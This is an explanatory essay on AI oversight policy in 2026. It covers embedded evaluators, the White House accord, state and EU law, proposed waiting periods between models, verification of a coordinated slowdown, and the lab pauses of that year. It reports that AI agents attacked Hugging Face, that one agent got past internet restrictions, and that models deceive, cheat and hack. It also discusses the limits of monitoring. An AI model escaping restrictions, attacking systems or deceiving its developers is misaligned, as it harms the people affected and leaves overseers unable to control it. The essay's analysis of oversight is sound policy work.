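An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company over a long period and can see how the company builds its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

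The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than one contract if it published a damaging report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

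METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. This access is separate from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is going. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations.

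The security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. If all six independent researchers spent 40 hours a week reading agents' transcripts, at an hour per transcript, they would read 240 a week, while Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000. The team can't replace the company's own review, so it has to choose a few important questions, such as whether the monitors work or who approved a change to the training data.

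Evaluators may also get less access than the pledges suggest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but thinks they have not given them full employee-like access. He thinks this is because protecting the companies' intellectual property is expensive and annoying.

### Findings that others can test

An evaluator's conclusions can be correct even if no one else can check them. For example, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions in its report on Anthropic's pace. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent, but outsiders still can't find the evaluator's mistakes.

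To reach a sound conclusion, evaluators need to choose which projects they examine. If the company chooses, it can leave out the worst project without hiding anything in the others. According to Tom's Guide, METR investigates incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees, and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An evaluator with only the transcripts could establish what an agent did but might never learn that a scoring rule had rewarded that behaviour.

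The evaluator must be free to publish its conclusion, its method and a list of what it could not check, so that others can test the conclusion. Some evidence will have to stay secret. Anthropic argues that details of its speed-up could help others go faster, which is reasonable but also suits the company commercially. A company could show the secret evidence to a second evaluator with different funding, who would try to reproduce the result. Evaluators could also publish predictions, such as the scores they expect from the next two models, so that everyone can later check whether they were right.

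### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and senior executives of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

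The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

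The first layer matters most for AI research because it covers training, before any release. The third layer is weaker than Amodei's proposal because an auditor could satisfy the accord by visiting once a year to examine controls that the company had selected. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore report success after very different audits.

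The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. It does not limit the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

### What the law requires

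California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with AI developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

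SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only in some circumstances, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent's escape from a test may therefore not count if it hurts nobody.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

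The European Union's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that its developer never releases can fall largely outside them.

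Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The month can begin long after a company has started using the model internally.

None of these rules requires a company to get permission before a model starts building its successor. Disclosure rules also depend on companies taking them seriously. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to.

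Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the requirements would also cover models used only inside companies, and regulators could block training or deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the proposal's chances, but Trump could veto it.

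### The case for slowing down

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Within a day or so, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.

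The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming could sign such a letter, because preparing tools that may never be needed has little downside. The tools take time to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger might not have them when it wanted them.

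By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers now worry about. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, testing, more careful operations, and understanding what happens inside models.

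Delaying a dangerous capability by one to two years would require a large slowdown. If the capability is 6 to 12 months away at the present pace, and progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, returning to the old pace would delay it by 6 to 12 months. To delay it by one to two years, developers would have to cut the present pace to a third.

The argument also assumes that safety research can advance while capabilities slow down. Anthropic's experiment, in which agents reduced ten known failures, is some evidence for this, since researchers could do that work with existing models. Pachocki's experience is evidence against it, because important safety methods emerged only from work on more capable models. A slowdown would help least with faults that don't appear until models become more capable.

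### A waiting period between models

Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar a newly trained frontier model from working on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend that period. Staff would use the time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

If a company must wait *w* days before using its current model to build a new one, and building takes *b* days, each generation takes *b* + *w* days.

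| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 7 days | 21 days (3 times as long) | 97 days (14 times as long) |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait makes little difference. The wait matters much more if AI becomes able to build its successor in a month or a week. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the research gets. This design is sensible for people who disagree about an intelligence explosion, because it has little effect unless something like one begins.

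The table overstates the delay, because the company could keep working on the successor with an older model during the wait and could make a bigger improvement in each generation. Someone also has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and which work counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

### Conditions for a joint slowdown

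A waiting period at one company leaves its competitors free to carry on, so Amodei also wants companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. They would have to agree on what starts it, how to verify it, when it ends and who settles disputes.

A **trigger** has to be measurable before the danger arrives. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one year, is a natural candidate, but METR's staff and Anthropic's staff interpreted the same data slightly differently. Companies in a race would have an even stronger incentive to choose the interpretation that let them continue. A waiting period largely avoids this problem because it applies to every new frontier model.

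A slowdown in AI development can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Companies can plan around a date, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem the slowdown was meant to address. A condition such as "when alignment is good enough" could prolong the slowdown indefinitely, since researchers don't agree on how to measure alignment. A compromise would be a fixed period that an adjudicator could extend for stated reasons.

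The **adjudicator** needs technical staff, access to secret data, and independence from every company involved. Companies can't simply appoint one and agree to slow down, because agreements between competitors to hold back products can break competition law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the regulator would then become the weak point. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

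**Verification** has to make cheating a bad bet. If a company gains *G* from secretly continuing and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is above

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

Inspectors need to catch only a quarter of violations to deter cheating if the penalty is three times the gain, but 80 percent if the penalty is a quarter of the gain. When the only penalty is embarrassment, as under a voluntary accord, inspection may not deter a company that expects to win the race by cheating.

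Training runs are hard to verify because the same chips train models, run experiments and serve customers. An inspector can see a data centre and measure the electricity it uses without knowing what it is computing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both cases. Inspectors would need to know whether the company was using those answers to change the model. A company could also spread the work over several sites or describe a large run as a series of small experiments.

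A fixed limit on computing power would become weaker every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a developer can get the same result next year with a third of the computing power. The limit would have to fall by two thirds a year to hold the largest models at the same level of capability, and faster if automated research speeds up algorithmic progress.

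Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem because they can see training plans, code and records of chip use. That is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any agreement. But they would have to work at every company that could cheat, including those in China. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would help them discuss an accident but wouldn't show either side what the other was training.

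### The case against slowing down

A slowdown could put the least careful developer in the lead. If the companies that take risks seriously stop for six months and the others don't, the world may get equally powerful AI with weaker safeguards. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two that didn't include China could erase their lead. But companies that are ahead can delay somewhat without falling behind, and Amodei thinks export controls on chips can lengthen the American lead.

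Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". There would be a strong argument for speed if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage and could control it, but building it first is no victory if nobody can control it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both governments suspect that a slowdown would favour the other side, so a joint one is unlikely soon.

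Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Paris technology conference in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers should make AI safe by working in the open, and objected to the idea that it is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. Huang has since signed the White House accord, which includes audits but no slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, but open development does let many more people look for faults. It gives less protection against a model that causes harm inside the company developing it, or one that nobody can withdraw after its release.

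Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Slowing down would be justified only if it prevented a harm large and likely enough to outweigh those deaths, and the forecasts of such harm are unproven. If Ramez Naam is right that AI's feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, developers would give up real benefits to avoid an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway. This uncertainty makes a short waiting period easier to defend than a long general pause.

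Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Le Pogam argues that large companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, so they would write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. A law that applied only to the most expensive training runs would spare most start-ups, but it could still protect today's leading companies from the next serious competitor.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". He also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give society more time to prepare for new products, but it would not reduce the danger inside the companies and might increase it, since outsiders would see even less of the strongest models.

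### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. Company statements, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), describe the first three pauses in the table, and Amodei's November essay describes the last.

| Start | Company | What it paused | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
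| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Attacks during tests and gaps in monitoring | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent that got past internet restrictions | No end date given |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Precaution | At least six weeks, to January |

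Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week. In September it gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so when OpenAI itself was confident in its additional safeguards.

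Anthropic's November delay is the more informative case because no accident forced it. The company wants to improve alignment and protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has also found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei promises to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

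The delay covers only part of Anthropic's work. The company continues its smaller research projects and can keep improving models that have already finished pre-training. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before Amodei's announcement.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it does in six weeks what used to take about three months. Its competitors did not wait, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

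Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how shareholders would react if a long delay made the company lose customers.

A single company can therefore stop important work for several weeks, even when there has been no accident and competitors are close behind. No company in 2026 showed that it would pause for six months while a rival released a better model, and no outside body had the power to force one to.
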